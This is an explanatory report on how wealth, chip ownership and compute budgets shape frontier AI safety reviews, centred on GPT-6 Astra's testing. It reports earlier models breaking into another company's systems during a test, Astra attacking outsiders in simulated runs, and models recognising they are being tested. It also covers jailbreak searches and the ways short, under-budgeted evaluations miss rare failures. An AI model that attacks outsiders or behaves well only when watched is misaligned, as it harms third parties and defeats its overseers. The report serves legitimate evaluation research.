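# Money, AI compute and influence over safety review and public oversight

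## What money can buy in a safety review

In an AI safety review, a company, and sometimes outsiders, test an AI model and judge whether it is safe enough to use and release. The tests, called *safety evaluations*, check what dangerous things a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards hold. *Frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do most of this testing on their own models, though they also let a small number of outside organisations and government institutes take part. Testing takes computing power, access to unreleased models, time and skilled staff, and frontier developers already have these or can afford them. This raises the question of how far wealth affects what reviewers find, how fast they finish and who sets the terms, and whether it should.

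*Compute* means the specialised chips, and the time on them, that a company needs to train, run and test a model. Engineers often measure it in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and every token uses a little compute. A test in which a model spends hours on a single hacking problem can therefore cost far more than a multiple-choice quiz. Outsiders usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers, and they pay by the token. *API credits* are prepaid API use. A developer that gives an evaluator free credits is making a *payment in kind*, which is support in the form of credits, access or equipment instead of money. When the developer releases the model, it describes its tests and safeguards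 in a document called a *system card*.

### One model from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model is a convenient example because OpenAI published an unusually long account of its testing. The review began during training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen its controls after earlier OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during a hacking test. It held back one large training run until 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

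Astra had to pass what OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls blocking alignment evaluations before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as people intend, and it is blocking if failure stops the next step. OpenAI also gave access to the model to a government institute and to *third-party evaluators*, which are organisations outside the developer that carry out safety evaluations.

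| Tester | Subject of the test | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, with the model's written reasoning visible for two |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and tasks; refusal of harmful requests | Versions with and without safeguards |
| Irregular | Hacking of real software and hardware, among other tasks | Sealed environments without public internet |
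| Gray Swan | Hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads | 1,810 selected attacks |
| Four private red-teaming firms | Ways round the safeguards | Feedback on which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt |
| UK AI Security Institute | Behaviour in simulated hacking tests and safety research; how well humans can monitor the model | Limited time; some planned tests unfinished |

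The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a section on CAISI's work, and a February 2026 system card from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists joint red teaming with CAISI, in which testers play the attacker. Neither institute issues licences, and UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) described the science as too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. Both institutes depend on the developer's consent, and even with it a test can remain incomplete. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI reported fixing a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but UK AISI could not properly run the tests needed to verify the final version.

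OpenAI decided internally to release Astra, with little involvement from regulators. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. No law yet requires developers to hire outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. Some campaigners want legislatures to create *independent verification organisations*, which a state would certify or license to check AI systems against safety criteria.

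The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations received Astra first and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. Those first organisations had *priority access*, which means use of a model, or of a testing service, before others or on better terms. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes automatic monitoring after launch, which runs whenever the model uses tools for customers, at "significant compute cost".

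### What wealth can supply

Five things in this process either cost money or are granted by people who have it. Compute is the easiest to measure. OpenAI used automated attackers to search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. It put one measured part of that search at the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100 GPU, or almost 23 years. That figure excludes the compute that the attacking models used, so the total was higher.

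*Model access* covers which version of a model a tester receives, for how long, which safeguards are switched off, and whether the tester can read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the biological content filters disabled. This kind of access has no market price. The developer owns the model, so even an evaluator with a large budget needs the developer's permission to test it this way.

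An *evaluation slot* is a place in the limited schedule of a body that tests models. According to UK AISI's 2024 plan, light automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. A standard test with manual work takes one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests, with full expert red teaming and sometimes trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks. Slots are scarce partly because an institute that spends a month on one developer's model has fewer people available for the next.

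Money can also provide the *income of the evaluators*. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of a test and accepts no funding for other tests. An arrangement in which the party being judged chooses and pays its judge is called *issuer-pays*. The name comes from the credit-rating business, where the borrower who issues a bond pays for its rating. A newer arrangement is the *embedded evaluator*, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic announced one in September 2026 with the consulting firm Accenture, which already had other business with Anthropic.

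Money can also buy *a say in making the rules*, through lobbyists, election spending, or staff with the time to sit on standards committees. In late September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House document promising to monitor their systems and work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR took it as a sign that no government regulation would follow for now. Such closeness between companies and government raises concern about *regulatory capture*, the steady shift of regulation towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. The signatures show that the companies were involved, which is not enough to establish capture.

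### The advantages at stake

A developer may want deep private testing, so that it can find and fix flaws before anyone else sees them, but shallow testing by outsiders, so that they have less to report. For Astra, OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days, and SecureBio received four, having already cut the scope of its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Apollo had three days and found few cases of misbehaviour. It did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about alignment in either direction, because the window was short and the model's reasoning frequently included statements that it was probably being tested.

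The *choice of what to test* can matter as much as the depth of testing. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra extremely hard hacking problems and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Astra attacked none of them. UK AISI wrote a different test, in which a model stuck on a hacking problem appeared to have internet access. In 60 of 499 simulated runs, Astra took malicious action against outsiders, for example by trying to get hostile code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500. UK AISI cautioned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently on a real network. Still, OpenAI's test alone would have made Astra look safer. To its credit, OpenAI published UK AISI's result in its own system card.

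A *second try* is harder to judge, because a review is meant to lead to repairs and retesting. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that got a model to help write attack code, and the company added countermeasures and kept testing. This is a proper use of a second try. The advantage becomes questionable if a rich developer can repeat a test until the model passes by luck, or can tune the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault.

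An *earlier decision* has commercial value because a developer that finishes its review first can sell first. An early evaluation slot would bring the date forward, as would enough chips to run a month's tests in a week. Wealth can also make it easier to delay a release, as OpenAI did with Astra, because a company with other products on sale can better afford to wait.

The last thing money might buy is a *milder report*. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, is not obviously gentle towards its client, OpenAI. It reported that Astra had solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, and that offensive use of it could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems". It also thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security, which a suspicious reader might take for softness. SecureBio tries to prevent the problem by giving developers no authority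 to remove unfavourable findings, though they see its reports early and may mark confidential business information.

### Influence, by-product and obligation

A developer is *buying influence* when it gives or withholds something of value to change a review, for example by telling an evaluator that next year's contract depends on removing one paragraph. Most societies forbid the equivalent in a courtroom. Verdicts and votes are *blocked exchanges*, goods that a society has decided nobody may buy or sell. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on its results, which would rule out such a bargain. The rule is a precaution and does not show that a developer has ever proposed one.

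A rich developer can also gain an advantage as a by-product of its wealth, without any bargain. OpenAI used 200,000 GPU-hours to test its own safeguards, not to sway a reviewer, and it ran the tests on chips it owned or rented for its business. A company with a tenth of the compute would have had to search less widely for jailbreaks. The advantage may serve the public, since criminals cannot use a jailbreak that the developer has closed, but it leaves the developer better informed about its model than anyone who might contradict it.

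*Being made to pay for one's own review* is different because the government initiates the payment. It could charge every developer a testing fee, much as car owners pay for a compulsory inspection. Or it could impose a *pooled levy*, a compulsory charge that goes into a common fund, which someone other than the developers spends on evaluation. Paying buys a developer no influence if it chooses neither the evaluator nor the terms. But if it can choose among evaluators and switch after a harsh report, the arrangement becomes issuer-pays.

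METR, a non-profit evaluator, gets some of the compute it uses on developers' products for free. NPR quoted METR as saying that this and its work with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". A developer might give free use simply because it can easily spare it, and still gain some goodwill.

### When an advantage counts as shown

Intentions are hard to observe, so money can be shown to have bought an advantage only if there is evidence that the review would have gone differently without it, with a different finding or decision, a wider or narrower scope, a later date or a harsher report. The best evidence would be a comparison, such as the same evaluator testing the same model on a small budget and a large one, or drafts of a report from before and after a developer intervened. If an informed person asserts the effect but nobody has made the comparison,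 the claim is an allegation, and if there is only a plausible mechanism, the effect is a possibility.

SecureBio's four days with Astra illustrate how hard it is to show that money changed the outcome of a safety review. The evaluator disclosed that it had reduced its scope and received less time than agreed, which is good evidence that its test was shallower than it could have been. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators are so rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He may well be right, but bargaining power can come from owning the model as well as from wealth, and a poor developer in a hurry might also have offered four days. No one outside OpenAI knows whether twenty days would have changed the decision to release.

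## Who owns AI compute and what ownership gives them

A developer can limit an outside test because it owns the model, and perhaps also because it or its business partners own the chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. The industry calls these companies *hyperscalers* because of the size of their data centres. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together held just over 5%.

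### How Epoch counts chips

Few companies publish how many AI chips they have, so Epoch AI starts from sales. For Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, Epoch uses the company's reported revenue and estimated chip prices to calculate how many chips Nvidia shipped. It then compares the result with Nvidia's published figures of 4 million chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million from the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025.

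Dividing those chips among owners takes more judgement. Nvidia has repeatedly attributed about half of its data-centre revenue to its four or five largest customers, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch AI starts from these estimates and checks them against what the customers spent on buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending while Meta was expanding its AI work. That seemed implausible, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. Epoch counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as belonging to those companies.

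Epoch measures computing power in *H100-equivalents* rather than number of chips, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

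The unit ignores memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where raw calculation is usually the bottleneck. Safety evaluation mostly involves running a finished model, often as an agent that works through a long task. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a second index that Epoch built for this kind of work. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit operations but 4.6-fold in estimated capacity to run agents. Blackwell chips made up half of the total by the first measure and 73% by the second. Ownership shares may therefore understate the lead that companies with the newest chips have in the kind of compute evaluators need. However, when Epoch checked the newer index with one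 model, Nvidia's GB300 delivered only about half of the predicted output.

Epoch AI's main figures also leave out chips smuggled into China and count many chips when the chipmaker delivers them, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Epoch has no full breakdown of the owners outside the named companies. The headline share also varies between Epoch's publications. Its newsletter gives about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both versions show a modest rise since early 2024, so the rise is more certain than the exact share.

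Epoch's ownership shares stop at the end of 2025, and the market has changed quickly since then. The same five companies spent $230 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in that quarter, about half the total capacity of Google's TPUs at the end of 2025. The five may still not have gained share, because Nvidia attributed most of its data-centre growth in the quarter to January 2026 to other customers.

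### Owning chips and using them

Epoch AI's ownership figures count a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft as Microsoft's. This matters because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used or rented, whoever owned it.

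| Developer | Compute in December 2025, in H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI has the best foundation, because OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch converts power into chip counts using the specifications of the Nvidia chips on sale each year. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and Google rents many out. Epoch acknowledges in *Our estimates of how much computing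 power is used* (2026) that its estimation models involve some guesswork.

Before publishing these figures, Epoch concluded in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. It estimated that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million H100-equivalents would have been running if installation took three months, and about 12 million if it took six. The medians in the table add up to roughly 6.1 million, which is 38% of the 16 million and 51% of the 12 million, so Epoch's conclusion still holds if installation took three months but not if it took six.

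This may not last long, though. In an illustration by Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their share reaches about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Spending has kept pace so far. Epoch's Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic has also begun to buy chips and install them in rented data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), so it is starting to own compute as well as use it.

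### From concentration to influence

Checking a frontier model takes compute, and most compute belongs to the companies under review or to their suppliers. Whoever supplies a scarce resource can set terms for its use. If all of this is true, the companies under review can shape how others check them, either directly or through their suppliers.

Checking takes compute, and the claim about ownership is roughly right, but it groups together companies with different interests. Google and Meta own chips and train frontier models, so they are themselves under review. Oracle matters here mainly because it rents compute to other developers. Some companies that rent out compute also have a large stake in the developers that use it. Google has committed to invest up to another $40 billion in Anthropic and Amazon up to $25 billion, according to Deccan Herald's *Anthropic’s CEO says it could grow by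 80 times this year*. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from sales through the cloud businesses of Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. If a bad safety report delayed a new Claude model, those companies would lose money too.

SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic for about $3.1 billion a month and also owns SpaceXAI, which competes with Anthropic. A harsh report on Claude might therefore hurt SpaceX's chip rental business and help SpaceXAI. Besides the hyperscalers, dozens of smaller cloud companies own chips, as do national laboratories and ordinary firms. A few of the smaller cloud companies also depend on frontier developers, as CoreWeave does, but an evaluator can probably find a provider with no stake in the result.

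A cloud company could try to influence a safety review by refusing to serve the evaluator, charging it more, or serving larger customers first. Epoch's data cannot show whether any company has done so, because they cover quantities of chips and include no contracts with evaluators.

Being crowded out is more likely, because it doesn't require anyone to intend it. When GPU prices rise, an evaluator with a fixed grant can afford fewer tests. Epoch reported in May 2026 that GPU-hour prices had risen about 30% that year and considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, later put the rise in spot prices (the price of chips rented at short notice) at over 40% since February. Buyers that need large, secure blocks of chips pay even more. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000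 GPUs, which Patel estimates is about twice the spot price.

Compute contracts may also affect safety review by putting financial pressure on the developer. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure over about ten years and must pay roughly 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Inc. Russia, relaying a Reuters report on the company's draft prospectus for its stock-market listing. A company with such commitments needs steady sales to cover them, which makes it more expensive to delay a release for a long safety review. This is a reason to expect hurried reviews, though not evidence that Anthropic has shortened one.

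### Could evaluators simply rent the compute?

A more serious problem with the argument is that review needs very little compute by the industry's standards. OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in Astra, equivalent to 200,000 hours on an A100, is a large piece of safety testing. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the measured part of the search took at most about 2.2 × 10²³ operations. That is roughly 0.2% of 10²⁶ operations, the training threshold at which California's law on frontier models begins to apply. Even if the complete review, including the attacking models, took ten times as much compute, it would use about 2% of the compute for such a training run.

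An evaluator could rent that much compute. Patel's figures imply a spot price of a little under $2 an hour for an H100, a faster chip than the A100. At that price, 200,000 hours would cost about $380,000. That is a lot for a small non-profit, but a government institute or a large charitable foundation could afford it without help from a frontier developer. Concentrated ownership would not stop them, since they would need only a tiny part of the 29% of chips that the hyperscalers do not own.

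Money alone does not give an evaluator full access to a model that only its developer can run. A model consists of its *weights*, the numbers it acquired in training, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret. An evaluator that rents a thousand H100s from a small cloud company still cannot run Astra on them. It must send its requests to chips that OpenAI or one of OpenAI's partners controls. It can buy ordinary API use of a released model, but only the developer can grant access to unreleased versions or versions without safeguards. Some developers, such as DeepSeek, publish the weights of their models. Evaluators can download these open-weight models, rent chips from any provider and test the models for as long as they can pay for the chips.

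Developers' shortage of chips is real, but it's a weak excuse for keeping outside tests short. In its IPO filing, Anthropic described an environment "where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It runs its chips as one pool for training, research and customers, so any time it gives outside testers reduces what it can sell or use for research. But a job worth $380,000 is about 0.004% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Staff time, security and the launch date are probably greater constraints.

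Owning chips lets a rich developer test its own model at scale without asking anyone, and may raise the prices evaluators pay for compute. But the power to stop or narrow an outside test comes mostly from holding the model's weights, which a developer could do with rented chips and modest revenue. Concentrated chip ownership is therefore weaker evidence of control over outside testing than it first seems.

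### Laws that single out large developers

Wealthier developers also face more scrutiny, because legislators have used compute and revenue to decide who must follow the strictest rules. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

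California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise those assessments and disclose how far third-party evaluators took part. Illinois's SB 315 also selects developers by size, and its duties include an audit.

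The richest companies are unlikely to fall below these thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, about nine times California's revenue threshold. The compute thresholds are also low for companies of this size. At full rated speed, all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about eight hours. A real training run would take longer because it uses only part of a company's chips and never reaches the rated speed.

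Money can therefore bring scrutiny as well as influence. In California, a start-up with a weaker model can face lighter duties than OpenAI does because it is poorer. But the scrutiny has limits. Under both the EU and the California rules, the developer still does much of the testing itself, and a rich company can more easily afford the lawyers and engineers needed to comply. Outsiders also struggle to verify training compute. Epoch, which specialises in such estimates, has limited data on the training of closed frontier models after early 2025. And a threshold based on size can miss a small developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply, for instance by training it on the outputs of a larger one.

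### Public compute

Governments could give evaluators chips so that they depend less on companies. Britain has gone furthest in connecting public compute with safety testing. UK AISI has priority access to the country's AI Research Resource, whose main machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. OpenAI had about 320 times as much compute at the end of 2025, so Isambard-AI is far too small to keep up with frontier training, but it is large for evaluation work. It could run the measured part of OpenAI's 200,000-hour search in under two days if other scientists gave up their time on it.

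The American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024. Researchers at American universities and non-profits can apply for time on government supercomputers and commercial clouds. The pilot's early priorities included safe and trustworthy AI, so some safety evaluators qualify. Its initial capacity amounted to a few thousand H100s. The pilot also depends on gifts from companies. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in API credits for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society, and Microsoft and Nvidia contributed cloud computing. A public body allocates these gifts, which partly separates the donors from the recipients, but evaluators who use OpenAI's credits still work on its equipment and under its terms of use.

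California's planned public cluster, CalCompute, is at a much earlier stage. SB 53 created a consortium to design it and report by 1 January 2027, but the work depends on funding from the legislature. The law did not pay for any chips, so evaluators cannot count on CalCompute yet.

The European Union has built more computing capacity than Britain. By October 2025 it had selected 19 *AI factories*, centres that offer supercomputer time and technical help. One of them uses JUPITER, a German supercomputer with about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. The programme mainly helps European start-ups, smaller companies and researchers develop AI. An evaluator could apply as a small company or a research group, but it would compete with applicants who are building products, and safety testing doesn't get the kind of priority that UK AISI has in Britain.

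These programmes are already big enough to support serious testing of open-weight models. They can also provide compute for supporting work in other tests, such as running the automated attackers that search for jailbreaks. To test a closed model on a public machine, the developer would have to agree to install its weights there. It would have good reason to worry about theft, since dozens of unrelated research groups may use the same supercomputer. A government that wanted such tests would need to build a secure, separate system and persuade or compel developers to use it, and the chips would be a small part of the total cost.

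## How compute changes what a safety evaluation finds

An evaluator that has chips and permission to use a model still has to decide how many tests to run and when to stop each one, and both decisions affect the result. If a *run* (one attempt by a model at one task) ends without dangerous behaviour, the model may be safe, but the behaviour may also be rare, or the model may have hit its token limit before showing it. A larger compute budget makes it easier to tell which explanation is right.

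### What the extra money pays for

The simplest way to use more compute in a safety evaluation is to repeat each test. Language models' outputs are partly random, so a model can refuse a harmful request nine times and comply the tenth.

A bigger budget also allows longer runs. An agent attacking a simulated network has to try something, read the error message and try again, and every step uses tokens. Evaluators usually cap the tokens per run to limit costs. Very long runs also require software that replaces the early steps with a summary, because a model can only read a limited amount of text at once.

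This software is part of the *scaffold*, the programs and prompts that turn a language model into an agent. A good scaffold takes engineers' time more than compute, and it can matter more than the amount spent on running the agent. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition, compares two agents on a web-browsing test. One scored 40% at a cost of $1,577, and the other, which used a different model and scaffold, scored 42% for $171.

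An evaluator can also *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This can stop the model from refusing requests and show what it could do for someone who had stolen it. The training takes fairly little compute, but for a closed model it requires the developer's cooperation.

Finally, hundreds of long runs produce more transcripts than a small team can read, so evaluators can pay for another model to read them and flag suspicious passages. Transcripts can change how a score should be interpreted. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of AI agents, removed one scaffold after finding in its logs that the scaffold had leaked test data.

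### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs in 1% of runs, that chance is 26% with 30 runs and 95% with 300.

If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An evaluator that has seen no failures can find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate by setting this chance to 0.05, or one in twenty. The bound is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*. After 30 clean runs it is about 9.5%, so the evaluator cannot rule out a model that misbehaves almost one time in ten. After 300 clean runs it is about 1%.

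According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), hacking runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Epoch AI recently allowed up to $300 per run on hard mathematics problems.

| Runs | Chance of catching a 1% failure | Chance of catching a 0.1% failure | Upper bound if all runs are clean | Cost at $10 a run | Cost at $300 a run |
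|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% | 9.5% | $300 | $9,000 |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 3.0% | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 1.0% | $3,000 | $90,000 |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 0.1% | $30,000 | $900,000 |

These costs are for a single task. UK AISI has a suite of 71 short hacking tasks, and 300 runs on each would cost about $213,000 at $10 a run. Rarer failures cost more to detect. To have a 95% chance of catching one that occurs once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs, which would cost $300,000 at the same price. If people used the model a million times a day, they would encounter that failure about 100 times daily.

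In UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, the model attacked outsiders in 12% of runs under the looser instructions and 0.4% under the stricter ones. A tester with only 30 runs would have had a 98% chance of seeing at least one attack under the looser instructions, but about an 11% chance under the stricter ones.

Researchers can also mistake an absence of failures for evidence of safety when they have run too few trials. In one experiment in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), tool failures were set to occur at random in 0.1%, 0.05% or 0.01% of trials. None occurred in any of the 90 batches, which had up to 50 trials each. About 88 of those batches would be expected to have no failures, so the result came from the small number of trials and not from the model's behaviour.

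### When runs are not independent

The table assumes that runs are independent, which often isn't true. Suppose a model always misbehaves in 1% of situations and never in the others. An evaluator that tries 300 different situations, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of finding the problem. If it instead tries ten situations 30 times each, it does the same number of runs but has less than a 10% chance.

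*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) found that the risk of a rare behaviour often lies in the few queries most likely to trigger it. The risk from these worst queries grows predictably as the number of queries rises, so an evaluator can forecast it from a small sample. When the researchers used 900 queries to predict the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. This helps a tester with little money, but an error of that size can mean predicting one incident a month when the true rate is one every three days.

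The runs are also not independent if the model notices that it is being tested and behaves well in all of them. In that case, 300 clean runs provide little more evidence than a handful. Apollo Research faced this problem with Astra, whose reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that a single policy of behaving well when tested limits how much all the observations together can reveal.

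The same work proves that when runs are independent, for any scoring rule and any maximum number of runs, there is a failure rate below which a clean result cannot count as informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. Evaluators can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the scoring rule. If they also count borderline answers as failures, the failure rate rises and may become high enough to detect within their budget.

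Many safety testers search for prompts that make the model fail, as OpenAI did with its automated attackers, instead of sampling prompts at random. Searching usually finds failures faster, but as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, finding one input that triggers a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs. The number of jailbreaks found may therefore depend more on how long the testers searched than on how weak the model is.

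### Token limits in hacking tests

*More compute, more capability* (UK AISI, 2026) provides the best evidence that budget changes a safety result. It compares results on AISI's hacking tasks at different token limits. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that the best models had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about two hours. With a cap of 50 million, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% steeper at the higher cap, so an evaluator with a small budget would have underestimated what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

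The effect is this large because agents run out of tokens on long tasks first. UK AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. When UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on such simulations in April 2026, its performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit.

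UK AISI found that its success rate rose by about the same amount every time it doubled the token budget, so each further gain takes more tokens than the last. Going from one million tokens to two million takes an extra million, while a similar gain from 50 million takes another 50 million.

Extra compute raises scores less evenly in other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger compute budgets than published tests normally allow. Scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and by about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. The mathematics result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical test, and SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, the gain was about 0.3 points.

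The SWE-Bench Pro result is small because evaluators already allow up to about 16 million tokens for that test. UK AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the token budget rises from one million to ten million. Extra tokens help most when the usual cap is too low, and evaluators have to try a higher cap to find out whether it is.

Larger budgets also seem to help more when an agent can check its own work, as in hacking, where it can check whether it has broken in. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger budget raised agents' success on a hacking test but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive test, in which agents investigated attacks from security records. The agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the key evidence. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that performance stopped improving in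 long runs and that agents which made several attempts struggled to pick out the right one. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), however, all four agent systems kept improving up to 100 million tokens, with smaller gains towards the end. On this evidence, a high token limit should matter more in a hacking test than in a test of, say, biological advice, where the model cannot try out its own instructions.

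### Five solutions for $220,000

Epoch AI has published an unusually clear record of what a larger budget bought, though in mathematics rather than safety. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of five models on 68 unsolved problems linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Astra's attempts cost roughly $20,000 in total.

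Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. These brought the number of problems solved to five, two and a half times the earlier number, and the total cost to over $220,000, 11 times the earlier cost.

Longer runs were probably the main reason for the increase. Solutions to the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, so the $300 cap would have cut off every one of those successful runs. Repeated attempts also mattered, because Astra solved two of these problems only once in three attempts each. But Epoch changed several things at once and tried some problems more often than others, so nobody can separate the effects with confidence. Epoch also ran 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems, and none succeeded.

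An evaluator that stopped after the first $20,000 would have accurately reported that Astra solved 3% of the problems. If the ability to solve one of the other three problems had been dangerous, the evaluator would have missed it.

### How the cost of testing has changed

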